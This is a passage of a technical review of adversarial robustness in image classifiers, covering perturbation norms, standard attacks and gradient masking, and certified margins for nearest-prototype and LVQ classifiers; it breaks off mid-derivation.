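# Prototype-based and winner-take-all classifiers as a defence against adversarial input perturbations

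## Small input perturbations and how resistance to them is measured

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. In the best-known cases, a neural network labels a photograph correctly but mislabels a copy that a person can hardly tell from the original. Szegedy and colleagues were among the first to demonstrate this, in 2013. The most common remedy since then has been to train networks on perturbed images. A smaller body of work changes the design of the classifier instead, either by labelling an input according to the stored examples (prototypes) closest to it, or by letting only the most active units in a layer pass on their signals (winner-take-all). Many defences of all kinds that looked strong in their inventors' tests have looked weak when other people tested them, so the methods of measurement need explaining before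 the designs.

Small perturbations can greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) attacked an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers. Its clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images) was 94.36%. Each colour value in those images runs from 0 to 255. When the attack could change each value by at most 1, accuracy fell to 49.09%. It fell to 4.86% with a limit of 2 and to zero with a limit of 4.

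### The size of a change

Those images come from CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour photographs of common objects in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so it can be treated as a list of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from 0–255 to 0–1, which is why budgets are written as fractions with a denominator of 255. A perturbation is a second list of 3,072 numbers added to the first, and a norm measures the perturbation's size as a single number. The table applies the four commonly used norms to two different changes to the same image.

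| Norm | How to compute it | One pixel turned from black to white | Every colour value shifted by 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ0 | count the changed pixels | 1 | 1,024 |
| ℓ1 | add up the absolute changes | 3 | 96.4 |
| ℓ2 | square the changes, add them, take the square root | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| ℓ∞ | take the largest single change | 1 | 0.031 |

The white pixel and the faint shift are almost the same size in the ℓ2 norm. The white pixel is 32 times as large as the faint shift in ℓ∞, but the faint shift is about a thousand times as large in ℓ0. (Strictly, ℓ0 counts changed numbers, but work on images usually counts changed pixels.) So the claim that a classifier "is robust" is meaningless without a specified norm and perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed in that norm.

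For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. Attacks that change only a few pixels have budgets in ℓ0. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) allows 5 or 10 pixels against an ordinary network and 20 against networks trained to resist attack. The other standard dataset, MNIST, contains 70,000 grey images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Its budgets are much larger, typically 0.3 in ℓ∞ and around 1.5 in ℓ2. The digits are nearly pure black and white, so a classifier can remove most changes of 0.3 by first rounding every pixel value to 0 or 1. No similar step works on photographs, so a good result on MNIST is weak evidence about CIFAR-10.

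### What the attacker knows, and the standard attacks

A threat model states what the attacker may change, by how much and in which norm, and what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, or build perturbations on another network and hope they also work on this one. Serious evaluations assume the white-box case. A white-box attacker can also use any black-box attack, so a properly run white-box evaluation should never make a model look safer than a black-box one does.

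Most white-box attacks work by climbing a loss function $L(x, y)$, a number that grows as the network's output for input $x$ moves away from the correct label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each of the 3,072 values, the direction and rate at which changing that value raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step, moving every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

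$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y)).$$

This is cheap but crude, since the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss a full step away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Proj}\big(x_i + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x_i} L(x_i, y))\big),$$

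where $\alpha$ is the step size and Proj moves any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. (This is the ℓ∞ version. Other norms need a different step direction.)

Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, with no fixed budget. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the attack as maximising $L(x', y) - \lambda \lVert x' - x \rVert$, with a binary search to choose $\lambda$ so that the perturbation only just succeeds. This gives a distance for each image, which an evaluator can compare with any budget afterwards.

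All of these attacks have settings, and badly chosen ones can make a defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove that choice. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists them: two versions of PGD with different loss functions, an attack called FAB that searches for a nearby decision boundary, and the Square Attack, a black-box method that tries random changes and uses no gradients. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) reports that when Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences, accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, and more than 30 percentage points lower in eight.

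The same attacks serve for defence. Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images and then adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed versions:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum can't be computed exactly in practice, so training approximates it with an attack, and a weak attack can leave the network vulnerable to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a network trained against one-step FGSM at a budget of 12/255 kept a clean accuracy of 80.23% but had 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget.

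### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. The measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because a better attack may find perturbations that the ones tried missed. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that one method of adversarial training scored 51.31% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under fifty steps of PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a difference due entirely to the choice of attack.

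Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which someone has proved that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. It is a lower bound, and no future attack can reduce it. One common route to a proof goes through the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between two inputs. If a function $f$ has Lipschitz constant at most $K$, then for any two inputs

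$$|f(x') - f(x)| \le K \, \lVert x' - x \rVert.$$

Suppose a two-class classifier decides by the sign of $f(x)$, where $f$ has Lipschitz constant $K$. To change the label, an attacker has to change $f$ by at least $|f(x)|$, which takes a perturbation of size at least $|f(x)|/K$. With $f(x) = 2$ and $K = 4$, no perturbation smaller than 0.5 can succeed. With ten classes, we repeat the calculation for each rival class and take the smallest bound.

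Robustness depends on the ratio of $|f(x)|$ to $K$, so a small $K$ is not enough by itself. Khan and colleagues point out that a constant function has the smallest Lipschitz constant but is useless, because it gives every input the same output. For deep networks, even a decent bound on $K$ is hard to find. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, and the easy bound, the product of all the layers' constants, can be so loose that the certified radius shrinks to almost nothing.

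*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids this by building a network from layers whose constants are at most 1 by construction. Its best CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 92.7% and a certified accuracy of 81.7% at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, falling to 68.6% at 72/255 and 55.8% at 108/255. These budgets are small. Shifting every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, about twelve times 36/255. The 81.7% is therefore not comparable with a robust accuracy at ℓ∞ 8/255 and does not show that certified models are ahead.

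### Gradient masking

A model can defeat gradient-based attacks without becoming any harder to fool. For example, rounding a network's ten class scores to four decimal places hardly changes its labels, because the highest score stays the highest on practically every input. But the rounded scores are flat almost everywhere, with tiny jumps in between, so the gradient is exactly zero at almost every input and PGD has no direction to move in. An evaluator who doesn't notice this will record a high robust accuracy, even though practically every perturbed image that fooled the original network still fools the rounded one.

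This is gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial perturbations still exist. The staircase has zero gradient between jumps but no finite Lipschitz constant, because each jump changes the output by a fixed amount and can happen across an arbitrarily small distance.

The attacker can get around the rounding by ignoring it when computing gradients. The general version of this method is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real model forward, but computes the gradient as if a smooth function replaced the component that has no useful gradient.

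Evaluators look for several signs of masking:

- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one. *Auto-ART* (2026) turns this comparison into an automatic check, with a threshold of 0.15 on the gap between the two results.
- One large gradient step succeeds more often than many small ones.
- Accuracy keeps falling as the attack gets more steps or more random starts, which means that the reported figure came from an attack that had not finished.
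- Accuracy stays high at huge budgets. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give all those grey images one label, so on CIFAR-10, with its ten equal classes, it can't get more than 10% of them right. Any higher figure is a failure of the attack.

For comparison, Amini and colleagues measured an adversarially trained ResNet-18 whose accuracy falls as expected with larger perturbations, from 84.59% on clean images to 49.12% at 8/255 and 11.97% at 16/255.

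Passing these checks is only weak evidence that a defence works, though. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences. The inventors had already tested nearly all of them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Tramèr and colleagues think adaptive attacks can't be automated, so AutoAttack, which is automated, can't replace them.

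### The yardstick for CIFAR-10

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack and lowers a model's score when someone finds a stronger attack. In April 2026, its top-ranked model on CIFAR-10 for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

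*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives a higher figure, 75.28%, as the top score. This is the result for MeanSparse, which adds an operator before each activation function in the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. The operator replaces any value close to its channel's average with the average itself, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues acknowledged this gradient masking and checked for it on a ResNet-18, where the improvement held up under the Square Attack and an adaptive attack of their own. The black-box Square Attack also left accuracy higher than the white-box attack did, at 60.30% against 50.37%, so this comparison showed no sign of masking either. But RobustBench now records that PGD combined with BPDA reduces the large model's accuracy to 73.10%, which eliminates the apparent gain of about 1.5 percentage points and puts the model slightly below the same network without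 the operator.

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports 76.4% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network with a prototype-based final stage. Wang used a different set of attacks, under which the unmodified network scores 74.1%, so the 76.4% isn't directly comparable with leaderboard scores, and 73.71% remains the baseline for judging later claims.

Reaching that score took a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, and with the ten-step attack common in adversarial training, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They predict that more computing power will bring slow gains and then a plateau near 90%. The test itself partly explains this limit. In a small study, people also scored only about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer looked like their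 labelled class. Even so, Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take some 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end processors.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs. Bunzel compared 96 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on the ℓ∞ leaderboard with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture and found that their clean accuracy was 7.59 points lower on average. The method doesn't guarantee robustness either, since the trained models are only known to withstand the attacks they have been tested against. Can changing the classifier's design, rather than its training data, make it less sensitive to small perturbations?

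## Nearest-prototype classifiers and learning vector quantization

A nearest-prototype classifier is about the simplest design one could use in place of a deep network. It stores a set of labelled reference points, the prototypes, and gives each input the label of the closest one. For images, a prototype is itself a list of pixel values, so one can look at it as a picture. With prototypes $w_1, \dots, w_M$ and labels $c_1, \dots, c_M$, the rule is

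$$\text{label}(x) = c_{k^*}, \qquad k^* = \arg\min_k \lVert x - w_k \rVert,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the ℓ2 norm, so that distance has its everyday (Euclidean) meaning.

The prototypes divide the input space into a Voronoi tessellation, in which each cell contains the inputs closer to one prototype than to any other. The border between two neighbouring cells is flat because it lies on the plane halfway between their prototypes. Crossing a border changes the predicted label only if the two prototypes have different labels, so the decision boundary consists only of those borders.

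Nearest-neighbour classification uses the same rule but keeps the whole training set as its reference points. On MNIST, it stores 60,000 images and computes 60,000 distances for each new input. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (Saralajew, Holdijk and colleagues, 2019) used 10 prototypes for MNIST in one model and 1,280 in another.

Storing fewer examples speeds up classification and can also reduce the effect of mislabelled training data. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, new inputs that are closest to a mislabelled training image get its wrong label. In *Margin Analysis of the LVQ Algorithm* (2002), Crammer, Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues argued that a small set of prototypes can be more accurate than the full training set because it overfits less to such noise. They also tried a vote among several nearby prototypes, the usual remedy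 for noise in nearest-neighbour classification, but it didn't help. They suggested that using few prototypes had already filtered out the noise.

### How LVQ moves its prototypes

Prototypes don't have to be training examples. Learning vector quantization (LVQ), which Teuvo Kohonen of the Helsinki University of Technology introduced in 1988, starts with rough positions and improves them. Each step of the basic version, LVQ1, takes one labelled training input $x$, finds the closest prototype $w$, and moves it:

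$$w \leftarrow \begin{cases} w + \alpha\,(x - w) & \text{if } w \text{ has the same label as } x, \\ w - \alpha\,(x - w) & \text{if it has a different label.} \end{cases}$$

A correct prototype moves towards the input and a wrong one moves away. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and an input at $(1, 0)$, a prototype at $(0, 0)$ moves to $(0.1, 0)$ if it is correct and to $(-0.1, 0)$ if it is wrong. The other prototypes don't move. *LVQ_PAK* (Kohonen, Kangas and colleagues, 1992), a software manual, recommends starting with $\alpha$ below 0.1 and stopping after perhaps 50 to 200 steps per prototype, because accuracy on new data slowly falls if training goes on too long.

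A later version, LVQ2.1, updates the two closest prototypes at once. If exactly one of them has the correct label, LVQ2.1 moves that one toward the input and the other away, using the same formula. To concentrate training near the decision boundary, it does this only for inputs in a window around the plane halfway between the two prototypes. With the manual's recommended settings, an input's distance to the nearer prototype must be more than roughly 0.54 to 0.67 times its distance to the farther one.

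The prototypes in LVQ2.1 drift apart, which is a serious flaw. Each prototype moves by an amount proportional to its distance from the input. When the classifier is right about an input, the wrong-class prototype is farther away than the correct one, so the push on it is larger than the pull on the correct one. The classifier is right about most inputs, so the pushes outweigh the pulls over time. The manual therefore advises using LVQ2.1 only for short runs with small steps.

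All these rules were heuristics. Kohonen motivated them with an argument about probability densities, but Villmann, Bohnsack and Kaden point out in *Can Learning Vector Quantization Be an Alternative to SVM and Deep Learning?* (2017) that the quantity the argument implicitly minimises isn't a valid cost function, because the "density" in it can be negative.

### The GLVQ cost

In 1995, Sato and Yamada, in *Generalized Learning Vector Quantization*, started from a cost function instead and derived the update from it. For a training input $x$, let $w^+$ be the closest prototype with the correct label and $w^-$ the closest with any other label, and let $d^+$ and $d^-$ be the *squared* distances from $x$ to each. Generalized LVQ (GLVQ) compares them through

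$$\mu(x) = \frac{d^+ - d^-}{d^+ + d^-}.$$

This lies between −1 and 1 and is negative exactly when the classifier labels $x$ correctly. The cost is the sum of $f(\mu(x))$ over the training set, where $f$ is some increasing function. Gradient descent on this cost moves both prototypes:

$$w^+ \leftarrow w^+ + \alpha f'(\mu)\,\frac{4\,d^-}{(d^+ + d^-)^2}\,(x - w^+),$$

$$w^- \leftarrow w^- - \alpha f'(\mu)\,\frac{4\,d^+}{(d^+ + d^-)^2}\,(x - w^-).$$

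For example, if the correct prototype is at $(0, 0)$, the incorrect one at $(3, 4)$ and the input at $(1, 0)$, the squared distances are $d^+ = 1$ and $d^- = 2^2 + 4^2 = 20$, so $\mu = -19/21 \approx -0.905$. With $f(\mu) = \mu$ and an unrealistically large $\alpha$ of 1, the correct prototype moves to $(0.181, 0)$ and the incorrect one to $(3.018, 4.036)$, which lowers $\mu$ to about −0.936.

The pull in this example is about 4.5 times as long as the push. LVQ2.1 would skip this input because the ratio of the distances, 0.22, falls outside its window. If it did update, the push would be about 4.5 times as long as the pull. The difference comes from the factors $d^-$ and $d^+$ in GLVQ's two updates. The pull gets the larger factor whenever the classifier is right, so GLVQ's prototypes settle. Sato and Yamada confirmed this on a two-dimensional toy problem, where the prototypes stayed a fixed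 distance apart under a GLVQ-like rule but drifted apart under LVQ2.1's.

The choice of $f$ determines which inputs affect training most. Sato and Yamada used an S-shaped curve, $f(\mu) = 1/(1 + e^{-\mu t})$, and increased $t$ during training. They weighted each input by $f(1 - f)$, which is largest at $\mu = 0$, on the decision boundary. Once $t$ reaches 10, an input on the boundary has about two thousand times the weight of the input in the example. GLVQ made more errors on their toy data with a straight line for $f$ than with the S-shaped curve. Saralajew and colleagues nevertheless used the straight line in their robustness tests.

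Sato and Yamada also tested GLVQ on 13,000 printed Chinese characters from 500 classes, with one prototype per class. Its error rate was 0.05%, compared with 0.11% for LVQ2.1 and 0.23% for using each class's average as its prototype. But they used half of the characters for training, so these rates correspond to about 3, 7 and 15 mistakes among 6,500 test characters. The inputs were 256 hand-designed measurements of stroke direction rather than pixels.

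GLVQ's loss function is still used. For example, *Skeletal Prototypes on Iterative Nerve Expansions* (2026) applies it to prototypes that are connected shapes built from vertices and edges instead of single points.

### Tangent LVQ

An older way to enlarge a prototype is to make it a flat surface instead of a point. Gradually rotating a handwritten 7 moves its pixel values along a curve in the input space. A point prototype covers only one point on that curve, but a tangent line stays close to the curve near the place where they touch. With several kinds of variation, such as rotation, shifting and stroke thickness, the line becomes a flat surface of several dimensions.

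Generalized tangent LVQ learns such surfaces from the data. Each prototype is an affine subspace, which means all the points $w + W\theta$, where $w$ is a fixed point, the $r$ columns of the matrix $W$ are directions, and $\theta$ is any list of $r$ numbers. The distance from an input to the prototype is the distance to the closest point of the subspace:

$$d_T(x)^2 = \min_{\theta} \lVert x - w - W\theta \rVert^2.$$

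If the columns of $W$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the minimum is at $\theta = W^{\mathsf T}(x - w)$, so no search is necessary. For example, if $w = (0, 0)$ and $W$ has the single column $(0, 1)$, the input $(1, 7)$ is 7.07 away from $w$ but only 1 away from the vertical line through $w$. The rest is the same as in GLVQ, with $d_T^2$ in place of the squared distance.

Saralajew and colleagues used 12 directions per prototype in the 784-dimensional space of MNIST images. They regard the method as GLVQ with infinitely many prototypes. One weakness is that the subspace is unbounded, although a 7 stops looking like a 7 if it is rotated too far. An input on the subspace but far from the prototype counts as a perfect match even if it doesn't resemble a digit. Saralajew and Villmann (2016), in *Restricted Tangent Distances for Local Data Dissimilarities*, worked out the mathematics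 of one remedy, which limits each entry of $\theta$ to a fixed range.

### With one prototype per class, the classifier is linear

Point prototypes are less exotic than they may seem. Expanding the squared distance gives

$$\lVert x - w_k \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\, w_k \cdot x + \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every prototype, so it has no effect on which one is closest. The closest prototype is therefore the one with the highest score

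$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert w_k \rVert^2.$$

With one prototype per class, each class's score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the classifier is linear. In the earlier example, the prototype at $(0, 0)$ always scores 0 and the one at $(3, 4)$ scores $3x_1 + 4x_2 - 12.5$, so the boundary is the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 12.5$. For the input $(1, 0)$, the second prototype scores −9.5, so the first one wins.

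Saralajew, Rees and colleagues (2018) point out in *Prototype-based Neural Network Layers* that the final layer of an ordinary neural network computes scores of the same form. The only difference is that the network learns the constant separately, whereas the prototype fixes it at $-\frac{1}{2}\lVert w_k \rVert^2$. This restriction hardly limits the possible decisions. Any linear boundary between two classes is also the boundary of a nearest-prototype classifier, because placing two prototypes as mirror images on either side of it produces that boundary. Prototypes can also reproduce linear boundaries between the ten classes of MNIST images, except in degenerate cases. So if a classifier with one prototype per class is unusually robust, the reason must be where training puts the boundary, not the form of its rule.

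More prototypes per class allow boundaries that no linear classifier can draw. Suppose that inputs are single numbers, with class A clustered around 0 and 10 and class B around 5. One prototype per class gives a single cutting point, which can't separate the classes. Two prototypes for A, at 0 and 10, and one for B, at 5, give cutting points at 2.5 and 7.5, which separate them. In higher dimensions, the boundary consists of flat pieces, and Crammer and colleagues note that enough small pieces can approximate any smooth boundary. In Saralajew and colleagues' tests on MNIST, going from 1 to 128 prototypes per class raised GLVQ's clean accuracy from 83% to 95%. But each extra prototype uses more memory and computation, and too many can cause overfitting. With one prototype per training example, the method becomes nearest-neighbour classification.

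### Why people expected robustness

LVQ had a reputation for robustness before anyone had studied it much under adversarial attack. Saralajew and colleagues base the theoretical case for this robustness on Crammer and colleagues' analysis of two kinds of margin.

The *sample margin* is how far an input can move before it reaches the decision boundary. For a correctly classified input, this is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ2 norm, so it is the number that a defender would like to know. Crammer and colleagues considered it hard to compute for LVQ, and unstable, since a slight shift of the prototypes can change it dramatically. They worked instead with the *hypothesis margin*, which is how far the prototypes can move without changing the input's label. The worst case is that the closest correct prototype moves straight away from the input while the closest incorrect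 one moves straight towards it. If $D^+$ and $D^-$ are the ordinary, unsquared distances to the two, they become equally far away once each has moved by

$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D^- - D^+).$$

In the running example, $m = \frac{1}{2}(4.47 - 1) \approx 1.74$.

The argument for LVQ's robustness is that training makes hypothesis margins large. Since a hypothesis margin is never larger than the sample margin, this keeps the decision boundary away from the data, so a small perturbation can't move an input across it.

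Crammer and colleagues connected LVQ training to large hypothesis margins by applying gradient descent to a loss that falls as the margin grows. The resulting update moves the closest correct prototype toward the training example and the closest incorrect one away from it. With the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, they identified this update with LVQ1, apart from a scaling factor. The match is loose, since LVQ1 moves one prototype per step and their rule moves two.

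For GLVQ, the claim is only a rule of thumb. The cost $\mu$ is negative whenever $m$ is positive, but a lower $\mu$ doesn't always mean a larger $m$. With the input fixed at $(1, 0)$, moving the correct prototype to $(0.9, 0)$ and the incorrect one to $(3, 0)$ improves $\mu$ from −0.905 to −0.995 but shrinks the hypothesis margin from 1.74 to 0.95. This is because $\mu$ depends only on the ratio of the two distances, whereas an attacker's budget is an absolute distance. What training maximises in theory matters little, because anyone can compute $m$ for each input after training.

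Large margins on the training set don't guarantee large margins on new inputs. Crammer and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error rate for new inputs. The bound is the share of training inputs with a margin below some threshold, plus a term that grows with the number of prototypes and shrinks as the training set grows. It covers ordinary errors, not attacks, and is very weak for image data. For MNIST with one prototype per class, the second term alone is more than 5, although an error rate can't exceed 1.

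The argument also depends on measuring distance on the input itself. If the classifier first transforms the input, as matrix LVQ does with a learned linear map, the margin is a distance between transformed inputs and may be a poor guide to changes in the original. But distance between raw images is a poor measure of how similar their content is. If a CIFAR-sized image of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every value flips, and the ℓ2 distance between the two images is 55.4, the largest possible. A plain grey image is only 27.7 away from either. Khan and colleagues give this weakness as the reason for putting a deep network in front of the prototypes, and *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that prototypes increasingly sit in learned spaces of this kind. In 1992, Kohonen and colleagues were already warning users always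 to preprocess their data properly when comparing LVQ with other methods. The robustness argument therefore applies most directly to raw pixels, where LVQ was never expected to be very accurate.

Any guarantee of an unchanged label depends on the remaining claim, that the hypothesis margin never exceeds the sample margin, and this is the premise that needs a mathematical proof. It holds in the running example, where the input $(1, 0)$ is $9.5/5 = 1.9$ away from the boundary and has a hypothesis margin of 1.74. But that example has only two prototypes. With hundreds per class, the nearest piece of boundary may lie between two prototypes that don't appear in the formula for $m$, and it isn't obvious that $m$ is still no larger than the distance to that piece. Crammer and colleagues stated the claim as a lemma in their conference paper and left the proof to a longer version.

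## The margin that guarantees an unchanged label

The missing proof takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be a correctly classified input, with $D^+$ and $D^-$ as before. An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$. By the triangle inequality, this can't change the input's distance to any fixed point by more than $\lVert \delta \rVert$. The correct prototype is now at most $D^+ + \lVert \delta \rVert$ away, and every incorrect prototype is still at least $D^- - \lVert \delta \rVert$ away. The label can't change as long as

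$$D^+ + \lVert \delta \rVert < D^- - \lVert \delta \rVert, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert < \tfrac{1}{2}(D^- - D^+) = m.$$

No perturbation smaller than the hypothesis margin $m$ changes a correct label. In the running example, with the correct prototype at $(0,0)$, the incorrect one at $(3,4)$ and the input at $(1,0)$, the margin is about 1.74. After any perturbation of size 1.7, the correct prototype is at most 2.7 away and the incorrect one at least 2.77.

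The proof never uses the position of the decision boundary, so it works for any number of prototypes. Suppose we add a second incorrect prototype at $(5.6, 0)$. It creates a new piece of boundary 1.8 from the input, closer than the old piece at 1.9. The old prototype is still closer to the input than the new one (4.47 against 4.6), so the formula for $m$ still uses it. The margin stays at 1.74, which is smaller than both boundary distances, as the proof requires. The perturbation may also make a different correct prototype the closest one, but this doesn't change the label.

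Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, in *Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (2020), proved the result for every distance that comes from a seminorm, which is like a norm except that it may assign length zero to a nonzero vector. Their proof uses a different argument and shows why the hypothesis margin, which is defined by moving prototypes, is relevant to moving the input. Adding $\delta$ to the input changes the distances in the same way as subtracting $\delta$ from every prototype. If some perturbation of size $r$ changes the label, then so does some shift of the prototypes by $r$, so the hypothesis margin can't be larger than $r$.

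*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) uses the triangle inequality directly, as above, which extends the result to semi-metrics. A semi-metric is any non-negative, symmetric distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. The number of pixels in which two images differ is a semi-metric but not a seminorm, since doubling a perturbation doesn't double the number of changed pixels. If a black-and-white digit differs from the closest correct prototype in 40 pixels and from the closest incorrect one in 61, no change to 10 pixels can alter its label. Voráček and Hein extended the result to certify robustness under a perceptual distance between photographs.

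The guarantee doesn't hold for squared distances because they violate the triangle inequality. On a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. GLVQ trains with squared distances, so anyone certifying a GLVQ model has to take square roots first. In the running example, half the difference between the squared distances is 9.5, five times the real distance to the boundary.

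### Why distances are easy to bound

The theorem is a special case of the Lipschitz argument for certified accuracy. By the triangle inequality, the distance to a fixed point has Lipschitz constant 1, and so does the smallest of several such distances. If the closest prototype is at distance $D$ and the input moves by $r$, that prototype is now at most $D + r$ away, so the smallest distance is at most $D + r$. The same argument applied from the new position back to the old one shows that the smallest distance can't have fallen by more than $r$.

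The classifier is right when $f(x) = D^-(x) - D^+(x)$ is positive. Since $f$ is the difference of two functions with Lipschitz constant 1, its own constant is at most 2, and the general radius $|f(x)|/K$ becomes $(D^- - D^+)/2$. In a deep network $K$ has to be estimated, but here it is 2 regardless of the number of pixels or the number and positions of the prototypes. The guarantee holds even for randomly placed prototypes, although their margins may be tiny.

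The distance to the closest prototype has a small Lipschitz constant, even though which prototype is closest can switch abruptly as the input moves. At the moment of the switch, the old and new prototypes are equally far away, so the smallest distance doesn't jump.

The same reasoning covers tangent LVQ, which uses the distance from an input to the nearest of the infinitely many points on a flat surface. *A Robust Prototype-Based Network with Interpretable RBF Classifier Foundations* (Saralajew, Rana and colleagues, 2024) later derived guarantees for some classifiers that add up weighted similarities to many reference points instead of picking the closest, provided that the reference points are in the input space.

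### The exact distance to a boundary

The hypothesis margin is cheap but usually smaller than necessary. For ℓ2 distances, it's almost as easy to compute exactly how far the input is from the boundary between two prototypes. The attacker needs the perturbed input to be at least as close to $w^-$ as to $w^+$:

$$\lVert x + \delta - w^- \rVert^2 \le \lVert x + \delta - w^+ \rVert^2.$$

As in the earlier expansion of the squared distance, the quadratic terms cancel. What remains is a linear condition on $\delta$:

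$$\delta \cdot (w^- - w^+) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert x - w^- \rVert^2 - \lVert x - w^+ \rVert^2\big).$$

The cheapest way to satisfy it depends on how the attacker's budget measures $\delta$. With an ℓ2 budget, the best move is straight along $w^- - w^+$. With an ℓ∞ budget, every pixel can move by the full amount at no extra cost, so the attacker moves all of them, each in the direction from $w^+$ to $w^-$. With an ℓ1 budget, it's best to spend everything on the pixel where the two prototypes differ most. Hölder's inequality covers all three cases and gives the exact radius for a budget in $\ell_q$:

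$$\rho_q = \frac{\lVert x - w^- \rVert_2^2 - \lVert x - w^+ \rVert_2^2}{2\,\lVert w^+ - w^- \rVert_{q^*}}.$$

Here $q^*$ is the dual norm. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other. In the running example, the numerator is $20 - 1 = 19$, and the prototypes differ by $(3, 4)$.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of (3, 4) | Exact radius | Smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary |
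| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ1 | 4 | 2.375 | (0, 2.375) |
| ℓ2 | 5 | 1.9 | (1.14, 1.52) |
| ℓ∞ | 7 | 1.36 | (1.36, 1.36) |

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*, had already derived the ℓ2 formula for classifiers that use the whole training set as prototypes. They also showed that earlier attacks, which moved the input straight towards a wrong-class training example, can miss the smallest perturbation. In the running example, moving straight towards $(3, 4)$ reaches the boundary after 1.93, while the shortest path, which runs parallel to the line between the two prototypes, reaches it after 1.9. The error can be much larger. On 100 MNIST images, the straight-line attack needed an average perturbation of 1.755 even when it could choose the best of ten attempts, while the true minimum was 1.491, so using that attack would have overestimated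 the classifier's robustness by 18%.

The choice of threat norm matters more in high dimensions. The ℓ2 radius is $\lVert w^+ - w^- \rVert_1 / \lVert w^+ - w^- \rVert_2$ times the ℓ∞ radius. This factor is 1 if the prototypes differ in a single pixel and rises to $\sqrt{d}$ if they differ equally in all $d$ pixels. For MNIST, $d = 784$, so the ℓ∞ radius can be up to 28 times smaller than the ℓ2 radius. An ℓ2 radius of 1.4 may therefore correspond to an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.05. For an MNIST model with 4,000 prototypes, Voráček and Hein report average lower bounds of 1.96 in ℓ2 and 0.16 in ℓ∞, a ratio of about twelve.

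Saralajew and colleagues point out that dividing an ℓ2 margin by $\sqrt{d}$ always gives a valid ℓ∞ margin. This conversion doesn't require knowing the prototypes, but it is cruder than the formula above, which uses the actual difference between each pair of prototypes instead of assuming the worst case.

### How much the hypothesis margin gives away

For two prototypes and an ℓ2 budget, factoring the numerator of the exact radius gives a simple relation between it and the hypothesis margin:

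$$\rho_2 = m \cdot \frac{D^+ + D^-}{\lVert w^+ - w^- \rVert}.$$

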